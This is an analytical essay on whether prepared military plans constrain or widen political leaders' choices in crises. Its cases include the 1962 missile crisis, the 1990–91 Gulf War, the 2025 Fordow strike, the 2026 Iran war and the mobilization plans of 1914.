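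In 1992 David Welch reviewed how well Allison's Models II and III had held up. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, reports that Welch and Art both object that nobody can tell beforehand when the organization's interests will prevail, because Allison allows national, organizational, domestic political and personal interests all to influence an official's position. Hoyt adds that attempts to link officials' policy positions to their jobs have not found a connection. He also cites Welch, Krasner, and Bendor and Hammond for the view that the missile crisis was a poor case for studying bargaining, because Kennedy could and did decide by himself. Hoyt would apply the bargaining model only when a group makes the decision, its members disagree, and no single member can settle the matter.

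These problems are serious for Model III but much less serious for Model II, which does not require predicting what a defense secretary will recommend. Model II concerns what the forces can do once somebody has decided. Even a president who is free to overrule every adviser still depends on staffs elsewhere to write the options.

### A test in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait in early August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, used the crisis to compare three accounts of decision making. In the first, the president dominates. In the second, agencies compete for budgets and missions. The third emphasizes organizational culture, meaning the beliefs that members of a service share about what it is for and how it should fight. They did not include Allison's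 Model II, so they did not directly test the effect of written routines, though much of their evidence is relevant to it.

They chose this crisis because all three accounts should explain it well. President George H. W. Bush was closely involved, the services were competing for a shrinking budget, and military cultures are strong. They divided the episode into five stages and compared each account's predictions with what happened. The stages were the first deployment in August, the decision in October to double the force, the final steps to war, the design and execution of the campaign, and the defense budgets before and after.

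Bush dominated in setting the goal and choosing among options. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to defend Saudi Arabia and give economic sanctions time to work on Iraq. Bush instead announced, with little consultation, that the invasion of Kuwait would not stand. On 10 October he heard a hastily prepared plan for the ground forces already in the region to attack straight into the Iraqi positions. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was appalled, and Richard Cheney, the secretary of defense, told his own staff to work on an alternative that would put troops in western Iraq. At the end of the month Bush agreed to raise the force from 230,000 to 500,000, and the army eventually attacked around the Iraqi flank from the west.

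This is good evidence for Krasner's view. Civilians rejected a plan, demanded a better one and got it, and the operation was too large to dismiss as improvisation by a few commandos. But the civilians had plenty of time. Nearly ten weeks passed between the invasion and the October briefing, and another three months before the bombing began. Kennedy had less than a week between seeing the photographs and announcing the blockade.

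Supporters of the organizational view can also cite limits on Bush's control. The large deployment he approved in August followed an existing contingency plan, Operations Plan 90-1002. Cheney had pressed the military for a wider range of options, with only partial success, before he and Bush settled on that plan. Scowcroft and his deputy, Robert Gates, suspected that the generals later asked for such large forces partly to discourage Bush from attacking. If so, Bush was not discouraged, but another president might have been.

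Some limits dated from well before the crisis, and the president could not have fixed them between August 1990 and that winter. The services had long given transport ships a low priority, and $600 million that Congress had approved for four more went to other programs or remained unspent. When the deployment began, only about a third of the reserve fleet sailed on schedule. A shortage of mine-clearing equipment helped rule out a landing on the Kuwaiti coast.

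Monten and Bennett conclude that presidents can get what they want in a crisis, but only if they push for workable options and watch how the services carry them out. They find that service culture explained the details of the campaign better than competition for budgets did. Their study covers one crisis and relies heavily on journalists' reconstructions and on later interviews with people such as Cheney, who had reason to remember pressing the generals hard.

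### What would count against this view

Krasner's argument can become circular. Whenever an organization gets its way, one can say that the president did not care enough to stop it, so no case could count against the argument. To avoid this, researchers need to measure a leader's attention independently of the result. One reasonable measure would be whether the leader asked for a specific change, set a date for it, and checked whether it had happened.

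The view would be hard to defend if leaders who met that standard, and who had appointed the officials concerned, still often failed to get the change. By Krasner's own account, the Cuban blockade was nearly such a case. It would also weaken the view if presidents with very different values kept ordering much the same operation from the same plan in similar crises.

The timing of leaders' successful interventions also matters. If nearly all of them came months before the forces moved, and hardly any in the last few days, then leaders control the plans mostly in peacetime. Krasner's argument would then apply to a leader who had read the plans early and asked for changes, but would barely apply to one who first saw them after the crisis had begun.

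## The view that prepared plans widen a leader's choices

Military planners would mostly accept that leaders have the most control over plans long before a crisis, but they think it is misleading to call the plans a constraint. Forces cannot design a weapon or rehearse a large operation in the days after a crisis breaks out, so on this view a president without plans would have very few options. When plans still leave few options, planners tend to blame civilians for giving guidance that was vague or too late.

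### Eisenhower's remark

The best-known statement of this view comes from President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War. On 14 November 1957, he repeated a saying he had heard long before in the Army to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of business executives who had agreed to fill government posts in an emergency. The Eisenhower Library records it as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything".

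He was explaining a story from the same speech about the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth. Before the United States entered the First World War, students there worked with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to study ground where Americans would never fight, and brought in maps of the area around Leavenworth. About two years later, American troops were fighting in both French regions.

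Eisenhower went on to say in the speech that emergencies are unexpected by definition, so the first step is to throw the plans out of the window and start again. But he added that people who have not been planning cannot start to work, "intelligently at least". He had used a milder version in a 1950 letter to an American diplomat, where he credited it to an unnamed "very successful soldier", according to Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020).

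Eisenhower was describing how planning helps the planners. People who have worked through a problem know the distances and shortages involved, and they know one another, so they can improvise faster. That benefit fades as officers change jobs, and it does not make up for a missing weapon or ship.

### An Iraq plan on the shelf

Planners know that a finished plan can be a bad one. In *Adaptive Planning* (2007), Robert Klein, then a war planner on the Joint Staff, described how Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, flew to Tampa on 26 November 2001 to hear the existing plan for an invasion of Iraq. Operations Plan 1003 dated from 1996 and had been updated in 1998. It called for 500,000 troops and a build-up lasting months, much like the war of 1991, and its assumptions were badly out of date.

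On 4 December Rumsfeld demanded alternatives, asking how the plan would work at short notice and what would change if the president accepted more risk. Rewriting the plan completely would take months, so a president who wanted to invade immediately would have had only the old plan.

Klein's diagnosis is close to Allison's. He wrote that political leaders who joined the planning process at the end met a "fait accompli", and he compared their position with Germany's in 1914. He proposed more planning, in which the secretary would review a plan repeatedly while the staff drafted it, and the staff would work out alternative branches, at least in outline, alongside the main plan. But Klein was describing how a new system should work, and it could help only with situations that someone had planned for.

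### Davidson's broken dialogue

Janine Davidson, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, gave a fuller explanation of why presidents so often dislike what they are offered. Davidson (2013), in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, argued that what looks like a clash of personalities usually has institutional and cultural causes. Officers expect clear guidance and then plan in great detail, while presidents expect to explore several ideas before committing themselves. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, called the result a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". It runs roughly as follows:

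1. A crisis breaks out, and the president asks what the military could do, at what cost and risk.
2. The officers ask what the president wants to achieve. They need to know, because protecting a city and overthrowing a government take very different forces.
3. The president cannot sensibly choose a goal without knowing what each would cost, so the guidance is vague or does not come.
4. The planners assume a goal and work out one course of action in detail, perhaps with a "high" and a "low" variant that get less attention. This can take weeks.
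5. The president treats their proposal as the start of a discussion and asks for something else. Events have meanwhile made some of the work useless, and the officers ask again for a goal.

This can happen without anyone being obstructive. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that politicians are "hard-wired to ask for options first" and work out their goals afterwards, while officers naturally start with the goals. Officers asked for options before they have done the work tend to answer cautiously. A former State Department official complained that the military's two options were "nonintervention or World War III".

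Sometimes planning does not start. President George W. Bush agonized over whether to intervene against the genocide in Darfur, in western Sudan. His military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request, and civilian officials never made one because they assumed it would leak. Officials may also order the military not to plan for an event because of political worries. "We don't have a plan because you prevented us from planning," one retired officer told Davidson and colleagues.

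Planning for Syria began in March 2011 and continued for two years without a settled goal, while the civil war made many of the options obsolete. Dempsey then sent the Senate a short public letter with five options, each with its own goal, costs and risks. The letter got around the lack of a settled goal by giving politicians rough estimates of the costs and risks of several goals to compare, but it took two years of work to produce.

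These cases support the planners' complaint about late guidance, but they do not show that civilians alone were to blame. When the Clinton administration wanted ways to counter al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options", according to James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser. The White House handed most of the work to the CIA. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) adds that political leaders almost always need information about the commitment, costs and risks. If so, officers who insist on a clear goal first are asking for something a president often cannot give. Davidson and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with former officials, many of them unnamed, so their study cannot show which side is more often at fault.

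### The strike on Fordow

The option to bomb Fordow, a uranium-enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain south of Tehran, took years to create. The United States bombed the plant in June 2025, and four days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the preparation at a Pentagon briefing. The transcript is in *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies deeply buried targets.

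In 2009, Caine said, an officer from the agency saw secret photographs of a construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and a colleague studied the site for more than 15 years, including its geology, its ventilation shafts and the equipment going in and out. They realized the United States had no weapon that could adequately destroy it. They worked with industry on the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb that only the B-2 bomber drops. The program ran hundreds of test shots and many full-scale drops on realistic targets.

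The plan assigned six bombs to each of two ventilation shafts. The Iranians covered the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack, and the planners allowed for that. At each shaft, the first bomb broke the cap, the next four went down at more than 1,000 feet per second, and the sixth was a spare. Engineers had set each bomb's fuze individually. The crews went to work on a Friday and were back at their base in Missouri on Sunday.

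President Trump could therefore order at short notice a strike that no president could have ordered in 2009. This is strong evidence for the planners' view, because no president could have had the bomb developed and built within a week in June 2025. The late change to account for the concrete also fits Eisenhower's remark, since people who had studied the shafts for years could adjust the plan quickly.

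Caine was praising his own organization, though, and a prepared option may not achieve its purpose. CBS News reported on a leaked initial assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the damage had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. A senior official at the agency called that assessment preliminary.

### The options before the 2026 attack on Iran

Eight months later Trump ordered a much larger attack on Iran, together with Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarizes the most detailed account of the advice he received, a Wall Street Journal report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Caine and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, briefed Trump several times. They presented plans to cripple Iran's armed forces and weaken its government while Israel attacked its top leaders.

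Vice President JD Vance suggested negotiating first and attacking swiftly if the talks failed. Trump considered this, but officials said the Pentagon's presentations of more "decisive" options persuaded him. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, strike American forces and allies, and end up with a harder-line government. Hegseth and Caine reportedly said they could manage any complications.

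The attack began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Within days Iran had almost halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. Nearly six months later, the war had no clear end, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026).

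American planners had expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, but apparently not in the way it did. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes years of war games in which Iran closed the strait after a major American attack. Dennis Ross, a former White House official, said that players focused on the strait first "every single time". But Pentagon planners assumed that Iran would lay large numbers of mines, which would have stopped its own tankers too. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, and its own oil kept moving for weeks.

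Accounts differ on what the administration did with these warnings. *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, by Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues at CNN, reports that the military had long kept plans for Iranian action there. Yet three of their sources said top officials had told lawmakers in classified briefings that they had not planned for Iran closing the strait in response to the strikes. Hegseth called the idea that officials had underestimated the problem "patently ridiculous". Argus Media quotes him saying the military had "a plan for every option here".

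The Navy was not ready to escort tankers, whatever plans existed. When Caine was asked about escorts at a briefing on 10 March, he said that "if tasked" the military would look at a range of options (*Secretary of War and CJCS, Air Force Gen. Dan Caine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Later that week Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the United States was "simply not ready" because its forces were busy attacking Iran. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had run simulations of such a war, thought that reopening the strait by force would take at least one Army division on the Iranian coast.

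Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke after the war had gone badly, when they had reason to recall giving warnings. The accounts of the war games are more reliable because some participants gave their names. These accounts suggest that planning had produced an accurate warning about the strait, but the administration began the war without forces ready to act on it.

Using a prepared option can also leave fewer options for later. Ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026) reported that by August Caine was privately warning that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals and that munitions were running low. Cooper briefed Trump on strike options again in October. Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026) reported that it was unclear afterwards whether Trump had decided to restart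 the war.

### Whether a ready option invites its own use

Critics of the planners' view worry that leaders use an option because it is ready. Munson saw this danger in the tidy military options for Syria, and the Wall Street Journal's account of Trump's choice between Vance's proposal and the "decisive" options is consistent with it. Past success can make a ready option more attractive. Iran did not close the strait after the June 2025 strikes, and officials took that as a sign that it would not do so the next time.

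Officers have a similar fear. Davidson and colleagues report that if one adviser mentions a hypothetical option and it leaks, the leak can force the Pentagon into a risky operation. This gives officers a reason not to mention options they could prepare.

The large share of plans that are never executed is weak evidence for the planners' view, because most of the situations in the plans never arise. Suppose a military keeps 100 plans, that 90 of the situations never occur, and that leaders carry out the plan in 6 of the other 10. Then 94 percent of the plans go unused, even though leaders used the plan in 60 percent of the situations that occurred. A better test would compare leaders' choices in these crises with their choices in similar crises for which they had no plan. That comparison would still be imperfect, because staffs prepare most carefully for the wars that leaders already think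 they may fight.

The plan to strike Fordow better supports the planners' view. Barack Obama, Joe Biden and, after his first term, Donald Trump all left office without ordering the strike, although Caine did not say when the bomb became good enough to use. Preparation can also discourage leaders from acting. Dempsey's five options for Syria were costly and inconclusive, and disappointed people who had hoped for a quick solution. The lack of a military option does not guarantee restraint either, since Clinton's officials turned to the CIA when the Pentagon offered them nothing.

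A ready option is probably most attractive when the alternatives are badly prepared. If so, leaders could make it less attractive by having diplomats and economic officials work out their proposals in similar detail. But the government often lacks the people to do this. According to Davidson and colleagues, many civilian agencies lack even a basic planning staff.

### Four questions of fact

Allison, Krasner and the planners can each explain many crises after the event. They disagree on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

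- **Could the armies of 1914 have changed their mobilization plans during the crisis?** If they could not, Allison is right about the most famous case, though leaders may still have wanted the war. If a workable change was possible and nobody insisted on it, Krasner's explanation fits better. The planners would ask whether civilians had requested an alternative in the years before.
- **Did the available options decide Kennedy's choice in October 1962?** Allison's account needs evidence that Kennedy wanted something the military could not or would not offer. Krasner's needs evidence that he could get alternatives when he asked for them. The planners would expect the options he could use to depend on earlier preparation.
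- **Did routine actions escape Kennedy's control?** He may have chosen the blockade freely and still been unable to control what ships, aircraft and missile crews did under their standing procedures. Krasner concedes much of this, so the dispute is over how often it happened and how dangerous it was.
- **How quickly can a new option be made?** If a determined leader can get a workable one in days, as Krasner's argument requires in a short crisis, a missing plan matters much less. If it usually takes months, the planners are right that preparation largely settles the choice. The answer is likely to differ between rearranging existing forces, as leaders tried to do in Afghanistan in 2001, and building a weapon that does not yet exist.

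## Whether the mobilization plans of 1914 could have been changed

In the last days before the First World War, officers in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna said their plans could not be changed. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army against Russia and leave France alone. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, needed an army on the Russian frontier after he had started sending it towards Serbia.

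Taylor took such answers at face value and concluded that railway timetables had imposed the war, an explanation Herwig calls "specious". Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, gives the timetables a smaller role. Generals and ministers across Europe believed that an attacker would win quickly, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger. Staffs who believed this planned only for fast attacks and thought that any improvised change would leave a frontier open to the enemy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, writing in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), argues instead that ministers knew how dangerous mobilization was and accepted the danger.

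### How much a day's delay mattered

Mobilization brings an army to war strength, and deployment moves it to the frontier. An army can in principle stop and wait after either step, but many leaders thought waiting would be ruinous. General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that every 24 hours of delay would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of French territory. A Russian minister spoke of "certain catastrophe".

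Van Evera compared the times at which governments gave their secret orders with the times at which their opponents found out.

| Measure | Orders sent | What Berlin knew | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | 4 p.m. on 25 July to early on 26 July | First reports early on 26 July, firm conclusion at 4 p.m. on 27 July | One and a half to two days |
| French preparatory measures | From 25 July | Very little by 28 July | Two days |
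| Russian general mobilization | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Rumours late on 30 July, confirmation at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July | 18 hours |

He estimates that a government could gain at most two to four days by moving first, allowing time for the opponent to respond. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, at one point thought Germany could safely start two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner, though on other days he was less relaxed about waiting. If he was right that Germany could start later, it could have waited while Britain made its last attempt at mediation, from 29 to 31 July.

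### Germany's missing eastern plan

Germany's war plan came from a memorandum that General Alfred von Schlieffen wrote in December 1905, at the end of his time as chief of the General Staff. He proposed to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go around the French fortresses and destroy the French army in about forty days. The troops would then turn against Russia. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) points out that the staff never worked out the move against Russia.

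Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, revised the plan by adding eight new divisions to the defence of Alsace-Lorraine and leaving the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could trade through it during a blockade. The staff had a separate plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, for sending most of the army against Russia, but Moltke cancelled it in 1913. After that, Germany had no plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first.

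The civilians could have objected. According to Stein, they firmly rejected the generals' requests for a preventive war, and Schlieffen probably lost his post for requesting one in 1905. But they explicitly approved the planning of operations and left its content to the soldiers. Only the emperor's office coordinated military and political planning, and Wilhelm was not capable of the task. Krasner's explanation fits this part of the history well, because the civilians had the authority to demand a second plan and did not use it.

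Sparing the Netherlands also forced the German right wing to advance through a narrow strip of Belgium past Liège, a fortress city with a vital railway junction. The army needed the city's bridges and tunnels intact. Moltke wrote before the war that the Germans could take Liège only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. He therefore planned to attack it with a few brigades at peacetime strength in the first days of mobilization, well before the main armies were ready.

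Other armies could mobilize and then wait at the frontier, but the German plan went almost directly from mobilization to the invasion of neutral Belgium. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had known for some time that the army meant to cross Belgium. Historians generally think that he learned only on 31 July, the day before Germany mobilized, that the plan called for an immediate attack on Liège. If so, he had conducted nearly all his diplomacy without knowing how few days would separate a mobilization order from an invasion.

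Germany could have called off the attack on Liège despite its timetables, since a few brigades could have stayed in barracks. But this would have given the Belgians time to prepare, and Moltke believed that would ruin the whole western offensive. Bethmann could have asked for a mobilization that stopped at the frontier, but he had about a day to think of it, and it would have meant giving up the plan's best chance of success.

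### The Kaiser's question on 1 August

Wilhelm signed the mobilization order late in the afternoon of 1 August. Minutes later a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It appeared to say that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality. The ambassador had misunderstood vague remarks by Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. Wilhelm was delighted. He called Moltke back and told him they could now simply march the whole army east.

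Moltke refused. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, that the arrangements had taken a year of work, and that trying to do so would produce a disorganized mob without supplies. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated Austria and France, would have given a different answer.

The two men then compromised. The army would deploy in the west as planned, and large forces might move east afterwards. Wilhelm also ordered the 16th Division not to enter Luxembourg, whose railways the plan required. A small party had already seized a station just across the border, and a second party soon arrived to call it back. Around 11 p.m., after King George V had explained that there was no British offer, Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead.

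This exchange is probably the best-known evidence for the timetable argument, but it does not show that Moltke's refusal caused the war in the west. Wilhelm dropped his request because the offer that prompted it had never existed. He also ordered an army that was about to invade to stop that evening, and it did so for several hours.

### Moving the trains and fighting the war

According to a popular account of the exchange on HistoryNet, one German army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons, organized into 280 trains. General Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's Railway Department, learned only after the war what Moltke had told the Kaiser, and took it as an insult to his department. In a 1925 book, he argued that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days. In *The Guns of August*, Tuchman describes a slightly slower version, in which the four armies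 would have been in place by 15 August and three more would have stayed to defend the west.

By a rough calculation, Staab was promising to run 700 trains a day for ten days. A corps had about 40,000 men, so a million men would make 25 corps and need 7,000 trains. If a double-track line could carry 60 trains a day in each direction, the move would fill about twelve lines. That is a lot, but Germany's rail network was unusually dense. The timing also helped, because Staab would have been redirecting trains that had not left. On the evening of 1 August, most of the army was still waiting for its reservists, and the corps would not start moving west for several days.

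Staab's railway officers had some practice at changing plans, because their yearly exercises included rerouting trains around broken lines and adapting to changes in the strategic situation. But nobody can test Staab's claim, and he had a grievance when he wrote and years to work out a schedule that he would have had to produce within days in 1914. The strongest point against Moltke is that he gave the Kaiser a technical answer without asking the head of the Railway Department.

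HistoryNet says that a carefully prepared eastern plan still existed in August 1914. Stein, the more reliable source, says that Moltke had cancelled it the year before. The staff may have had old timetables to start from, but the units and rail lines in them would have been out of date.

Trains can take a corps only as far as a station, where it needs shells, fodder, field hospitals, carts and guides who know the roads. The Germans had arranged all this for the Belgian and French frontiers. In the east, most Russian railways had a broader gauge, so German trains could not run on them, and no one had decided where the armies should march. Moltke was probably right on this point. A million men who arrived in mid-August might have needed weeks before they could attack.

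But Wilhelm did not need a quick attack. If France had really stayed neutral, the forty-day deadline would have disappeared, and the army could have defended the eastern frontier while its supplies caught up. Moltke judged the alternative by whether it would produce a rapid, decisive victory. This supports Van Evera's argument that officers ignored slower, more defensive options because they believed so strongly in attack.

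Moltke may also have been unwilling to change the plan. Annika Mombauer's 2001 biography portrays him as one of the strongest advocates of war in Berlin. In December 1912 he said of war, "the sooner the better". Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that in May 1914 Moltke urged him to provoke a war soon. Moltke was also frightened. When Conrad asked him that same month what Germany would do if the western campaign failed and Russia attacked, Moltke shrugged, said he would do what he could, and admitted that Germany had no superiority over the French.

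Germany could very likely have redirected its trains on 1 August, but it could not have launched a well-supplied offensive against Russia that month. Its options were narrow mainly because of Moltke's decision in 1913 and the civilians' failure to challenge it.

### Russia's partial mobilization

On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, Sazonov proposed mobilizing the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts. He left out Warsaw, which bordered Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, because he hoped to put pressure on Vienna without alarming Berlin. On 27 July Jagow gave some reason to think this would work when he told foreign ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south.

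General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the Russian general staff for only a few months, did not at first object to partial mobilization. But after the government announced on 28 July that it would begin the next day, his specialists insisted that they had no plan for it. General Anton Denikin later called the idea "pure improvisation". Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, told Tsar Nicholas II that restoring normal conditions for any further mobilization would take a long time. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that once a partial mobilization had started, a general one could not be carried out.

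Russia's generals had real technical reasons to oppose Sazonov's plan to mobilize only four military districts against Austria-Hungary. The plan left out the Warsaw district, whose troops and railways Russia would need in that war. Regiments in one district often drew their reservists from another, so calling up four districts would disrupt the others. It would also leave railway wagons in the wrong places for a later mobilization against Germany.

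On 29 July the Tsar signed orders for both a partial and a general mobilization, so that either could be sent. Austrian guns had begun shelling Belgrade, and Bethmann warned that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize. By evening the Tsar had agreed to general mobilization. Officers were at the central telegraph office preparing to send the order when the Tsar, who had just received a conciliatory telegram from Wilhelm, stopped it at about 9:30 p.m. Around midnight the army sent the partial order instead.

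The next morning Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich telephoned the Tsar, who refused to change his mind again. In the afternoon the Tsar met Sazonov, who by then agreed with the generals, and gave in after about an hour. The order for general mobilization went out at about 6 p.m. Yanushkevich had told Sazonov that he would smash his telephone once he received the order, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation.

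The Tsar was able to stop a general mobilization even when the telegraph clerks were ready to send the order. His advisers then changed his mind, partly with a technical claim that he could not check.

Russia's generals seem to have overstated the danger that a partial mobilization would disrupt a later general one. The partial mobilization ran for about 18 hours before the general one replaced it. The general mobilization then worked, and Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, sooner than the Germans had expected. But 18 hours is too short to show what a week of partial mobilization would have done to the railways.

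Sukhomlinov, the war minister, had not always thought partial mobilization absurd. In November 1912 he wanted to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district against Austria-Hungary, but the government dropped the plan after the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that it might well lead to war. Circumstances may have changed in the twenty months before the July crisis. During that crisis, according to Trachtenberg, Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings while making sure that Sazonov, the foreign minister, heard privately how weak Russia was. This made it difficult for Sazonov to know which of his statements to believe.

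Van Evera suggests that the general staff had avoided preparing a partial mobilization because civilians might have ordered it. He has little direct evidence for this and infers it from what the officers thought about Germany. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, perhaps after a surprise mobilization, so they thought it reckless to leave the German frontier uncovered. Yanushkevich said afterwards that a partial mobilization might have led to "a terrible disaster".

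That fear was reasonable, but it does not show that the railways made partial mobilization impossible. Even a badly organized partial mobilization might have worked quite well as a threat to Vienna, although it would have been a poor way to begin a war. The generals judged it as the start of a war, while Sazonov had initially wanted a threat. Russia therefore had a third, risky option on 30 July, which was to continue with the partial mobilization order already in force.

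Historians disagree about whether continuing with only a partial Russian mobilization would have kept the peace. According to Van Evera, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one, so he calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown". Trachtenberg argues instead that news of the partial mobilization finally convinced Bethmann that Russia was not bluffing. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann told Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement.

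The two accounts may describe different people, since on the day that Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate, Moltke urged it to mobilize against Russia. Count Leopold von Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. If the Tsar had kept to partial mobilization for two or three more days, Bethmann would at least have had time to press his case, though it is doubtful that Vienna would have listened.

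### Austria-Hungary's swing force

Conrad had planned for flexibility by dividing the army into three, because he might have to fight Serbia alone or Serbia and Russia together. Nearly thirty divisions would go to Galicia, the province bordering Russia, and eight to ten would face Serbia. About twelve more, mainly the Second Army, formed a swing force that could join either group. Conrad calculated that he had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight.

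Austria-Hungary's civilian leaders declared war on Serbia sooner than the army wanted. On 26 July, Conrad, the chief of the general staff, told Berchtold, the foreign minister, that he would not be ready to invade until about 12 August and would have preferred to delay the declaration. Berchtold answered that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, partly to head off mediation, and shelled Belgrade the next day. Its invasion did not begin until 12 August, so no military schedule forced the declaration of war.

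Austria-Hungary's war plan did get in the way of a possible compromise. On 28 July Wilhelm suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, which lay just across the river from its territory, and then stop and negotiate. But Conrad meant to invade mainly from the west and north-west, in order to destroy the Serbian army, and had not prepared to seize the city quickly. His troops first took Belgrade in December. A smaller crossing might have been feasible in early August, but nobody in Vienna seriously tried to arrange one, because Berchtold and Conrad did not want to stop at Belgrade.

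Mobilization against Serbia began on 28 July, so 1 August was the fifth day. Conrad knew of Russia's partial mobilization by 30 July and of its general mobilization on 31 July. By his own rule, he still had time to send the swing force to Galicia, but he had let it start for the Serbian frontier. At the last minute, Moltke asked Austria-Hungary to concentrate on Russia and not to attack Serbia as well. Trachtenberg notes that the Austrians refused. The allies had reached only loose agreements in 1909 and had never settled the details.

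When Conrad asked about turning the force round, his railway chief, Colonel Johann Straub, warned of chaos. Straub proposed letting the trains continue to the Serbian frontier, unloading the troops, and loading them again for Galicia from 18 August. Turning back at once might not have got the men there much earlier, because the lines to Galicia were going to be full of other divisions until that date.

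While the Second Army waited to go to Galicia, part of it joined the fighting in Serbia, and some of its troops could not leave on time. Most of the army reached Galicia in late August and early September, too late for the opening battles, which Austria-Hungary lost. The historian Norman Stone argued that Conrad had chosen to deal with Serbia first and later blamed the railways. Stone also thought the railway staff were much too cautious and ran troop trains everywhere at the pace of the slowest line.

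Straub's warning was probably close to the truth by the evening of 31 July, when trains were already moving, but it would have been much less accurate two days earlier. Conrad's plan was flexible, and he wasted that flexibility by waiting. The mistake damaged his campaign, but it came after the decision for war and so cannot help explain that decision.

### Whether ministers knew what mobilization meant

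Trachtenberg bases his argument on what each government understood about the others. Everyone, including the Russians, knew that Germany's plan did not allow it to wait while Russia prepared. A Russian document from November 1912 recommended using negotiations to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. In the July crisis Russia tried to keep its early measures secret, which would have made little sense if it had thought them harmless. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to say that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

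Trachtenberg argues that the risk of war served a purpose, because governments offer concessions when they fear war. Bethmann began looking for a settlement only when Russia's partial mobilization frightened him. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization then cut the diplomacy short. On 31 July Grey was ready to tell Germany that if it made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences, but by then Berlin was learning that Russia had mobilized. Still, Trachtenberg thinks there would have been little diplomacy to interrupt without the earlier military measures.

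His argument is persuasive about the general danger, but ministers were often ignorant of how their own plans worked. They could know that mobilizing might lead to war and still be badly wrong about how many days remained to prevent it. Bethmann seems not to have known about Liège until the last moment. Sazonov apparently thought that Russia could mobilize in secret. On the morning of 31 July, the German ambassador came to the Russian foreign ministry holding one of the red mobilization posters already up in the streets. According to the historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera quotes, the officials were stupefied.

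The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war in 1914 to a local punishment of Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to fight. He thinks the order of the mobilizations distracts from this simpler point. If he is right, a more flexible Russian plan would have made little difference, and Moltke's plan mostly served a purpose his government shared. Bethmann's message of 30 July is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument, though he may have been reacting to signs that Britain would fight.

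Herwig also argues that war was a deliberate choice and that the generals' demands had no effect until the politicians agreed. Conrad had called for war for years, and the politicians had turned him down every time. Herwig thinks the system worked as its leaders intended, though none of them foresaw the results, and he rejects Henry Kissinger's image of a "doomsday machine" that carried them into war.

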